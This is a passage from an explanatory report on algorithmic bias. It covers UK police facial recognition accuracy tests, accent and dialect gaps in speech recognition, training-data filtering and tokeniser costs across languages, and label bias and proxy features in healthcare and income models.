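Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more true matches, and the miss rate differs by group. At 0.9 the software missed 13% of the Black subjects who were in the database, 9% of the white subjects and 2% of the Asian subjects. For these photographs 0.85 looks like a much better compromise than 0.8, because it removed more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lowered the overall true positive rate only from 99.0% to 97.4%.

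The results also suggest that the differences between groups have more than one cause. Asian subjects had more false positives than white subjects but also more true positives, as would happen if all their scores were higher. A separate threshold could remove most of that difference. Black subjects had more false positives and, at the strict setting, fewer true positives. The algorithm was worse at telling genuine pairs from pairs of strangers in this group, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

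In a police search, a false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. When the testers gave every combination of ethnicity and sex equal weight and used a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When they weighted the searches to match arrest numbers, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%.

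The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but they don't show the risk to an individual innocent person. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests used for the weighting, so 9% is still a large excess. Part of the excess comes from the test database, where Black women were far more common than among people arrested. Even without a threshold, their share was 4%.

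### The replacement algorithm

The other test, described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), used the same volunteers and the same design. This algorithm scores faces on a different scale. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, and the highest score in a search for someone not in the database was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors of either kind for any group.

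Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, although only the differences by age were statistically significant. At 7,727, the true positive rate was 97.4% for Asian subjects, 95.2% for white subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects. The algorithm still scores groups somewhat differently, but this does no harm as long as the scores for genuine pairs and strangers are far enough apart for one threshold to separate them in every group.

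They may not stay that far apart in police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with the whole face visible, and a blurred CCTV image will tend to lower the scores of genuine pairs. The Police National Database is also about 90 times the size of the test database, which gives strangers more chances to score highly. Both differences would shrink the gap between 3,051 and 3,981. The testers also used the same photographs to find the safe range and to report perfect results, so new photographs could produce some errors at those thresholds. The new algorithm is clearly better on the photographs tested, but the test can't show that it will make no errors in police use.

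### What happens after a match

The Home Office and police argued that people would catch the software's mistakes. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government wrote that policing was confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. The government still asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to look into the matter.

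The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, whether or not any match was correct. Inspectors found that in some cases officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and they had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

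These findings undercut the assurance about human checks, at least as a general claim. Missing records are a particular problem because without them nobody can work out how often officers catch false matches, or whether they catch them equally often for every group. The laboratory's tests can't show this either, because they covered only the software's output.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A longer list of suspects can make a search look more productive even when the extra names are wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, did not know about the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory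 facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

False matches can lead to wrongful arrests. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and that police held him for close to ten hours. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most of the people affected by such errors and arrests in the United States have not been white, but also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match.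 These cases cannot establish error rates, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

Police also use live cameras, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police suspended theirs after academics found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. This does not necessarily mean that it misidentified Black people more often, but a camera that correctly spots 90% of the Black people on a watchlist and 70% of the white people would still expose the two groups to unequal policing.

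### Training data, anatomy and cameras

The best evidence that training data matter comes from tests on East Asian faces. Most of the algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested had high false match rates for these faces, but some algorithms developed in China had low ones. The obvious explanation is that the Chinese developers trained on many more East Asian faces. If these faces were inherently harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had high false match rates too.

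NIST compared finished products, though, and did not control what the developers trained on. The developers may have differed in other ways, such as which errors they worked hardest to remove. A proper test would train the same network several times and change only the mix of faces. The Chinese results also do not establish what caused the high rates for African faces, children or women.

NIST's current page lists underrepresentation in the training images as one possible reason that photographs of two different people from the same group get similarity scores that are too high. It also attributes false positives primarily to anatomical similarity between faces, which can cause them even in pristine photographs. Identical twins are the extreme case. The British volunteers included one pair, and every algorithm tested gave the twins a similarity score within the range typical of two photographs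 of one person.

The two explanations are compatible. How similar an algorithm rates two faces depends on which details its network has learned to measure, and a network trained on few faces from a group may miss the details that distinguish them. More training data can help with that, but it won't change the fact that some people look alike. The results from the Chinese algorithms make training data the more convincing explanation for at least part of the racial gap. There is weaker evidence that training data explains the gap between women and men. Women had more false matches across algorithms and datasets, which could reflect anatomy or an imbalance common to most developers' training sets.

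Effects of the database's make-up can also be mistaken for properties of the algorithm. NIST found raised false match rates in the elderly, but in the British test of the Cognitec algorithm, the rate for people aged 42 to 76 was only 0.1% at a threshold of 0.8. One likely reason is that NIST compares people with others in their own age band, whereas three-quarters of the British custody photographs showed people aged 40 or under, so older volunteers had fewer people of a similar age to be matched with. The British age group also included many middle-aged people, for whom NIST found smaller effects.

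Missed matches depend much more on the photograph. In US mugshots, taken with a standard setup designed to produce good images of people of all races, African American and white people had the lowest rates of missed matches. In lower-quality border-crossing photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets contain different people, grouped by race in one and by country of birth in the other. But a shortage of Black faces in training would not easily explain the reversal, because the same algorithms processed both sets.

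Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and either makes a missed match more likely. So does photographing very tall or short travellers at an angle because staff have not adjusted the camera. A border agency can fix these problems without changing the algorithm, and a traveller whom the gate fails to recognise can usually try again. Police searching with a CCTV image, however, have to use whatever the camera recorded.

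## Speech and language: accents, dialects and languages with little data

Speech recognition software turns speech into text for voice assistants, captions and medical dictation. As with face recognition, it can make more errors for one group because of the examples it learned from or because of poor recordings, and researchers often struggle to tell which.

### Counting errors in a transcript

The standard measure is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording, and a program finds the fewest corrections that would turn the machine's transcript into the human one. Then

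word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the machine replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose someone says "she told me the test was on Tuesday" and the machine writes "she told me the tests on a Tuesday". It replaced "test", left out "was" and added "a". That makes three errors in eight words, or 37.5%.

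Word error rate counts harmless and serious errors alike. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who says "on the on the rise" and a machine that writes "on the rise". The machine left out two of the five words spoken, an error rate of 40%, but kept the whole meaning. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a machine can add any number of words that were not spoken.

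### Black and white American speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. The error rate was above 50%, a level at which a transcript may be useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

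A speech recogniser has to match sounds to words and judge which words are likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues blamed the gap on the part of the software that handles sound, because the second task didn't seem to cause it. The systems' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, and public language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The researchers recommended training the part that handles sound on more African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation.

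*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer, publicly downloadable recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences. Every recogniser had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. The table compares four of the nine with the 2020 average.

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
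|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 (interviews) | 19% | 35% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B (IBM) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (NVIDIA) | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, so the table can't show exactly how much the gap has narrowed since 2020, but it does show that most current recognisers still have a gap. Whisper-large-v3 was the only one of the nine without a clear gap between Black and white speakers, partly because it also did badly on white speakers. Its error rate for Asian speakers was 3.3%.

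Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the largest ratio in the table but the fewest errors for Black speakers. In a 100-word message, it makes eight or nine errors for a Black speaker and about three for a white one. I would still choose it over Whisper for both groups, but the improvement has helped white speakers more.

Conversation remains much harder to transcribe. Li and colleagues tested an earlier version, Whisper-large-v2, on the collection that supplied the recordings of Black speakers for Koenecke and colleagues' study. The model's error rate averaged 22% across the collection's locations, but the test included no white speakers for comparison.

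### Other accents

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tracked accent gaps over time by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they measured the difference in error rate between mainstream American or southern British English and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the latest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

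A new system can also be much worse than an older one. Meta's MMS, which aimed to cover more than 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than the preceding system on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Developers can easily miss such a drop in accuracy. Of the 61 evaluations that Metzger and colleagues counted in the systems' technical reports, only 12 considered accent diversity at all. Their own comparison uses the worst accent in each set, so the gap for a typical accent would be smaller.

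Voice assistants that answer spoken questions directly may also treat speakers unequally, though the evidence comes from synthetic voices. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had a speech generator read the same 120 texts in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. They report signs of unequal treatment in two closed-source models. Even a model that transcribes an accent correctly can score the speaker lower.

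### Training data, microphones and model size

If scarce training data cause the gap, adding speech from the underrepresented group should narrow it. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers tested this by training a classifier to pick out African American English in unlabelled audio, then using the selected audio to train a recogniser further. This lowered the error rate on the dialect by 7.7% of its original level and narrowed the gap with mainstream English by 38.9%.

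Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also narrowed a gap by adding more Black speech but could not close it. They studied software that rates how well tutors talk to their students. Black tutors did better than white tutors when the software worked from human transcripts, but the speech recogniser's errors hid this advantage when it worked from machine transcripts.

Poor recording quality may explain some of the errors attributed to dialect. Koenecke and colleagues found the highest error rates in Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most features of the dialect. But the Princeville interviewers had also used tape recorders. Li and colleagues found that Whisper had an error rate of 56% on short clips from these tapes and 29% on clips of Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary. On clips from two places in Georgia, where interviewers had digital equipment,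 the error rates were 25% to 27%.

The microphone probably accounts for much of the difference, but it may not account for all of it, because the documentary supplied only 316 utterances from different people, and film-makers tend to keep clear speech. The microphone's effect also weakens the 2020 comparison, because the Black and white speakers came from separate collections of interviews. Having both groups say identical phrases rules out differences in vocabulary and grammar, but not in microphones.

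Recording quality is a less convincing explanation for the gaps that Ginjala and colleagues found, because their recordings all came from one collection made on mobile devices. Some groups may have had better phones or quieter rooms, but such differences seem unlikely to triple an error rate.

Li and colleagues also trained Whisper further on the interviews. Its average error rate on other clips from the same collection fell from 34% to 27%, but on the documentary it rose from 29% to 82%. Training on more speech from a group can therefore make a recogniser worse for that group if the new recordings are too narrow.

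Different features of a dialect can cause different speech recognition errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features in 10,036 utterances. Dropping "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test", mainly caused errors in that word. When both occurred together, their effects added up, with no clear evidence that either made the other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

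Larger models had mixed results on accents too. In the tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the larger Qwen3-ASR model was more accurate than the smaller one and had smaller relative gaps between accents. Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% to 13.2% between its small and medium versions, then rose to 19.0% in the large version. Half of the large version's errors were words nobody had said, though it rarely added words on American and Canadian accents. In one case it wrote "the 1st day of the" over and over.

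The companies trained these models on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Still, a company can't count on a bigger model to fix an accent gap. There is better evidence for adding varied recordings of the affected speakers, provided the company tests the result on recordings from another source.

### Wake words

Before a voice assistant transcribes anything, it has to detect its wake word, the phrase that activates it. If it often misses the phrase when people from one group say it, they have to repeat themselves. The detector has only about a second of audio to work with, and it must be small enough to run constantly on the device.

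López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, compared a Spanish detector's F1 scores across groups of speakers. The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. The detector scored 0.986 for men and 0.983 for women. The largest gap was 0.013 between age groups and 0.009 between accents. These gaps are tiny, and the test had only 47 speakers.

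The amount of training data only partly predicted which groups scored worse. Women scored lower than men, and speakers from northern Spain scored lower than those from central southern Spain. In both cases, the lower-scoring group had less speech in the training data. But people aged 21 to 30 scored best of any age group, even though the training data contained more speech from people aged 41 to 50. The researchers then hid random bands of sound frequencies during training to keep the detector from relying too heavily on any one band. They report that this cut the age gap by 84%, but their published scores imply a cut of about 60%, from 0.013 to 0.005. With so few speakers, either figure could be mostly due to chance.

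### How filters remove a group's writing

Developers train language models on web pages, but discard most of what they collect. One filter, the blocklist, removes every page that contains a forbidden word, usually an obscene one. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021), cited in Birhane's *Algorithmic Bias* (2026), found that blocklists disproportionately remove writing by and about minorities. For example, a list meant to catch pornography can also remove LGBTQI+ people's discussions of sexual health.

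In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American English in 12 public training sets. One of them, C4, exists in versions with and without a blocklist. A classifier labelled 447,032 of the 395 million documents in the unfiltered version as African American English, and 280,604 of the 365 million in the filtered version. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American English.

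However, the classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of the dialect checked a sample from C4 and found its recognisable features in fewer than half of the documents. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the 37% may therefore be song lyrics and lists rather than everyday writing.

Many developers now also use quality classifiers. They choose examples of good writing, train a model to recognise similar text, and keep the web pages that score well. A dialect that rarely appears among the good examples tends to score badly. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including several of this kind, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. But two of the other three used Wikipedia as a source of good examples, so formal examples do not always put the dialect at a disadvantage.

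The training sets differ greatly in how much of the dialect they retain. The dialect makes up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. Outsiders cannot make the same count for most leading commercial models, because the companies do not release their training data.

Removing the filters would not be a simple fix. Even after the blocklist was applied, the native speakers judged that about a quarter of the C4 texts they rated were stereotyping, though they often disagreed about which ones. Many of the texts did not come from speakers of the dialect, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated it. Transcripts of ordinary conversation would represent the dialect better, and most of the filters favoured them over lyrics and tweets, but few exist online.

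### Why some languages need more tokens

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. To build a typical tokeniser, developers start with single bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and find the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text. They merge this pair into a new token, then repeat the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If the sample is mostly English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", then "the", and common English words end up as single tokens. Pairs from a language that is rare in the sample are seldom the most frequent, so its words stay split into fragments.

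A tokeniser that has learned the common words in "The water is cold" needs four tokens for the sentence. In Amharic, the sentence is "ውሃው ቀዝቃዛ ነው", which has nine letters and two spaces. Each letter takes up three bytes, so a tokeniser that had learned no Amharic would need 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 tokens. If it had learned each letter but no combinations, it would need 11.

Real tokenisers fall between these extremes. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that languages in the Ethiopic script, which include Amharic, need 7.36 times as many tokens as English on o200k_base, an OpenAI tokeniser, and 2.47 times as many on Google's Gemma 4 tokeniser. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), OpenAI's software library assigns o200k_base to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the tokeniser did not improve between the two models. Languages in the Latin alphabet can be affected too. *The Invisible Language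 Tax* (2026) cites earlier work in which some European languages needed about 50% more tokens than English.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) gives formulas for the consequences. If R is the number of tokens a text needs divided by the number its English version needs, then

usable length = W / R

extra cost per 1,000 requests = P × (R − 1) × n × 1,000

where W is the most tokens the model can handle at once, P is the price per input token, and n is the average number of tokens in the English request. Suppose R is 7 and a model can handle 128,000 tokens. It then has room for only as much content as about 18,300 tokens of English would hold. At $2.50 per million tokens, a thousand English requests of 100 tokens each cost $0.25, and the same requests in the other language cost $1.75. Replies slow down as well, because models usually write one token at a time. A reply with seven times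 as many tokens takes roughly seven times as long.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* calculates that the same English text costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. For N'Ko, a West African script, switching from o200k_base to Gemma 4 would cut the estimated yearly cost of a busy chat service from $1,629,700 to $175,000. *The African Language Tax* points out that nearly all of this saving comes from a lower price per token, because Gemma 4's tokeniser handles N'Ko little better.

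Developers can reduce the inequality by giving neglected languages more of the tokeniser's vocabulary. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a study in which this cut the number of tokens per word by 15% to 30%. Some models read raw bytes instead of using a tokeniser. The Amharic sentence would then take 29 bytes and the English one 17. That ratio is much smaller, but mostly because the English sentence has become four times as long.

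### Accuracy across languages

Models also give more wrong answers in some languages than in others. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked models the same exam questions in synthetic English, Chinese and Korean speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered 80% to 82% correctly in English, 63% to 67% in Chinese and 62% to 64% in Korean. Changing the English accent changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

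The Chinese result is hard to explain by a lack of data, because Chinese is one of the languages with the most data. The synthetic speech may be part of the cause. When two speech recognisers transcribed the clips as a check, at least one got every word right in 91% of the English clips but only 68% of the Chinese ones. But in a smaller sample, human listeners rated the Chinese clips about as highly as the English ones.

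The test included no languages with very little data. For those, *The Invisible Language Tax* cites a study of 16 African languages, which found that models were less accurate in languages that needed more tokens per word. Splitting words into fragments may make them harder to learn. But a language that is rare in the text used to build the tokeniser is usually rare in the model's training data too, so the correlation can't separate the effect of splitting words from the effect of having little training data.

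## Wrong labels and features that reveal group membership

More data from a neglected group can help only if the data record the right thing. With label bias, a model can learn to treat groups unequally even when the dataset has equal numbers from each. The biased label is often a substitute for something that builders can't measure: arrests in place of crimes, past hiring in place of ability, or medical bills in place of illness.

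### Balanced data with slanted labels

Suppose the retailer now has the same number of files from groups A and B, and half of each group is suited to the job. In both groups, suited applicants score 2 on average and unsuited applicants score 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on correct labels passes everyone who scores above 1, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 84%.

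Now suppose supervisors wrongly record a share f of group B's suited workers as unsuited. If a member of group B has a chance η of being suited, the files show a lower one:

recorded chance = (1 − f) × η

The model passes people whose recorded chance of being suited is at least 50%, so the real chance for a member of group B must be at least 0.5 / (1 − f). When f is 20%, that minimum is 62.5%. The group's cut-off rises to 1.26, and its true positive rate falls to 77%. When f is 50%, the model rejects everyone in group B, however high their score, because the recorded chance never reaches one half. It therefore rejects all the suited workers in the group, even though the supervisors rated half of them correctly. This assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, which it often can even when it isn't given group membership.

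Arrest records can mislead a model in a similar way. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year, but police catch 60% of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other. The records then show arrest rates of 6% and 3%. A model that predicts arrests well will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it will appear accurate when tested against other arrest records.

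Labels made by software can be biased too. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained models to outline tumours in breast MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. Each scan came with one outline by experts and another by an existing program, whose outlines were worse for younger patients. They scored the new models from 0 to 1 by how much their outlines overlapped with the experts'.

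| Outlines used for training | Patients up to 40 | Patients 55 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Program's | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The age groups were the same size in both cases, but the program's labels widened the gap by 66%. These labels also distorted testing. When Parikh and colleagues scored the expert-trained model against the program's outlines, its gap appeared to be 0.056, which is 40% too large. In other cases, faulty test labels could hide a gap.

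A gap remained after training on the experts' outlines, so bad labels did not cause the whole problem. Giving every age group the same numbers of easy and hard cases barely changed the gap. Younger patients had larger and more varied tumours, which may be harder to outline.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

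*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients and included the tool's scores, medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

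At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

The tool used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the next year and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

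Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors and found that those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the reasons, Black patients received less care, so their bills were smaller, and the tool used smaller bills as a sign of lower need.

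To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only what the models predicted. They then looked at the top 3% of scores in data they had held back from training.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
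| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The new model found fewer of the most expensive patients but more of the sickest, which is better if the programme is meant to help sick people.

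The study's larger and better-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation with the commercial tool's scores. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual number of conditions, which a working model would have to predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

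Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and researchers kept the same inputs and training process but used a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

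A count of chronic conditions is still an imperfect label. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the new label could also understate need among people with poor access to care. Developers can at least compare several labels, as this study did, and see whether the choice changes who gets help.

### Missing people compared with wrong labels

The hospital study shows that a bad label can do great damage, but it doesn't compare that damage with the damage from missing data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by deliberately corrupting training data. They used five datasets of ordinary records and two of medical images, and chose a historically disadvantaged group in each. In one set of experiments, they removed some or all of that group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone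 but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative.

They left the test data unchanged, so the tests included the disadvantaged group even when the training data did not. They also excluded the attribute they were studying, such as sex or race, from the inputs. They ran each experiment ten times.

The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the original data, 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

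| Change to the training data | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 80% of women removed | 62% | 53% | 0.09 |
| All women removed | 62% | 41% | 0.21 |
| 20% of women's positive labels flipped | 61% | 40% | 0.21 |
| 80% of women's positive labels flipped | 60% | 7% | 0.52 |
| All of women's positive labels flipped | 60% | 5% | 0.55 |

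Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels did as much harm as removing every woman from the data. Few women in the data have high incomes, so this changed only about 2% of the women's labels. Even the worst case would have been hard to see in a single overall score. When all of the women's positive labels were wrong, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the share of real negatives that the model marks negative) fell only from 77% to 73%.

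Most of the other datasets showed the same contrast. In chest X-rays, removing all women from training raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while flipping all their positive labels raised it to 0.48. In photographs of skin conditions, removing all patients with very dark skin raised the gap from 0.09 to 0.11, and flipping their positive labels raised it to 0.28.

Removing a group from the training data sometimes helped that group. When Ceccon and colleagues divided the Adult data by marital status and trained only on married people, the true positive rate for unmarried people rose from 29% to 37%. In these data, 45% of married people have high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people. High incomes are therefore common in the married-only training data, which probably makes the model quicker to predict a high income for anyone.

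These results conflict with the common view that underrepresentation is a main cause of unfair models. This may be partly because features such as education and working hours predict income similarly for men and women, so group size matters little. If so, removing women takes away information that the model can largely learn from the data on men, whereas flipping women's labels adds false information that the model cannot detect.

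Scarcity still mattered when the training data included no women. The gap was then 0.30 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.25 for a support vector classifier, both larger than for logistic regression. The 80% test is weak evidence about groups with only a handful of examples, because a fifth of the women in a large census file is still a sizeable sample.

The comparison has other limits. Five of the seven datasets consist of records with a modest number of features, and the models for these are simple. Face and speech recognisers have to learn much finer distinctions, which they may not be able to learn from another group's examples. The percentages also aren't equivalent, and nobody knows whether real datasets more often lack 80% of a group or mislabel 20% of its positives. Real labelling errors probably cluster around borderline cases, whereas the errors here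 were random.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that if a group's labels are even slightly biased, the group may be better off left out of training. When 20% of the positive labels were flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status. The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. Their advice to use scarce, carefully labelled data for testing is more convincing, because every model needs a trustworthy test and some models gain little from more training examples.

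### Why deleting race or sex fails

Neither the hospital's tool nor the income models received the attribute on which their results differed. Several features together can act as a strong proxy even when each one is a weak clue. Suppose the retailer has equal numbers of male and female applicants. Of the women, 70% have worked part-time, 70% have taken a career break and 70% have worked in a shop. For men, each figure is 30%. Any one of these facts is a poor guide to sex. But if they are independent within each sex, the odds that an applicant with all three is a woman are

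(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

or about 93%.

If supervisors have underrated women, people with these three features have lower ratings on average than equally good people without them. Training reduces the loss by lowering the predicted ratings of people with these features, so the model penalises women without needing to infer their sex. It also penalises men with the same history.

Builders can measure how much the remaining features reveal about group membership by training a second model to predict the group from them. Ceccon and colleagues score this second model by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random member of the group as more likely to belong than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

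| Data | Hidden attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 |
| Adult | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.93 |
| German loans | Age (25 or under) | 0.79 |
| COMPAS (US defendants) | Race | 0.69 |
| Folktables (US employment) | Race | 0.68 |

The high score for sex in the Adult data is no surprise, because one of the remaining features records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

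Strong proxies concentrate the harm from wrong labels on the mislabelled group. In the retailer's balanced data, a model that can recognise group B applies the stricter cut-off only to that group. If nothing in the inputs distinguished the groups, the model would fit the average of the correct and incorrect records, and every applicant's recorded chance would be (1 − f/2) × η. With 20% of group B's suited workers mislabelled, the true positive rate would be 81% in both groups, instead of 84% in A and 77% in B. With half of them mislabelled, it would be 74% in both, instead of zero in B.

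The experiments produced both patterns. In the Adult data, where proxies for sex are strong, flipping women's labels left men's true positive rate almost unchanged. Proxies for race are much weaker in the COMPAS data, which come from a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The model had to identify defendants who would not reoffend. When the researchers flipped all of the positive labels for Black defendants, the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the groups only narrowed from 17 to 15 percentage points, although the model now missed most of the defendants it was meant to identify in both groups.

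Builders can also try to delete the proxies. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, lists the AUC for predicting sex in the Adult data as they removed the most revealing features one at a time. It was 0.93 with all 13 features, 0.87 with 12, and still 0.78 with seven, then dropped to 0.57 with six. The deletions helped, because label errors widened the gap less as the proxies weakened. But deleting features doesn't correct the labels, and discarding more than half of the inputs will often remove information that the model needs.

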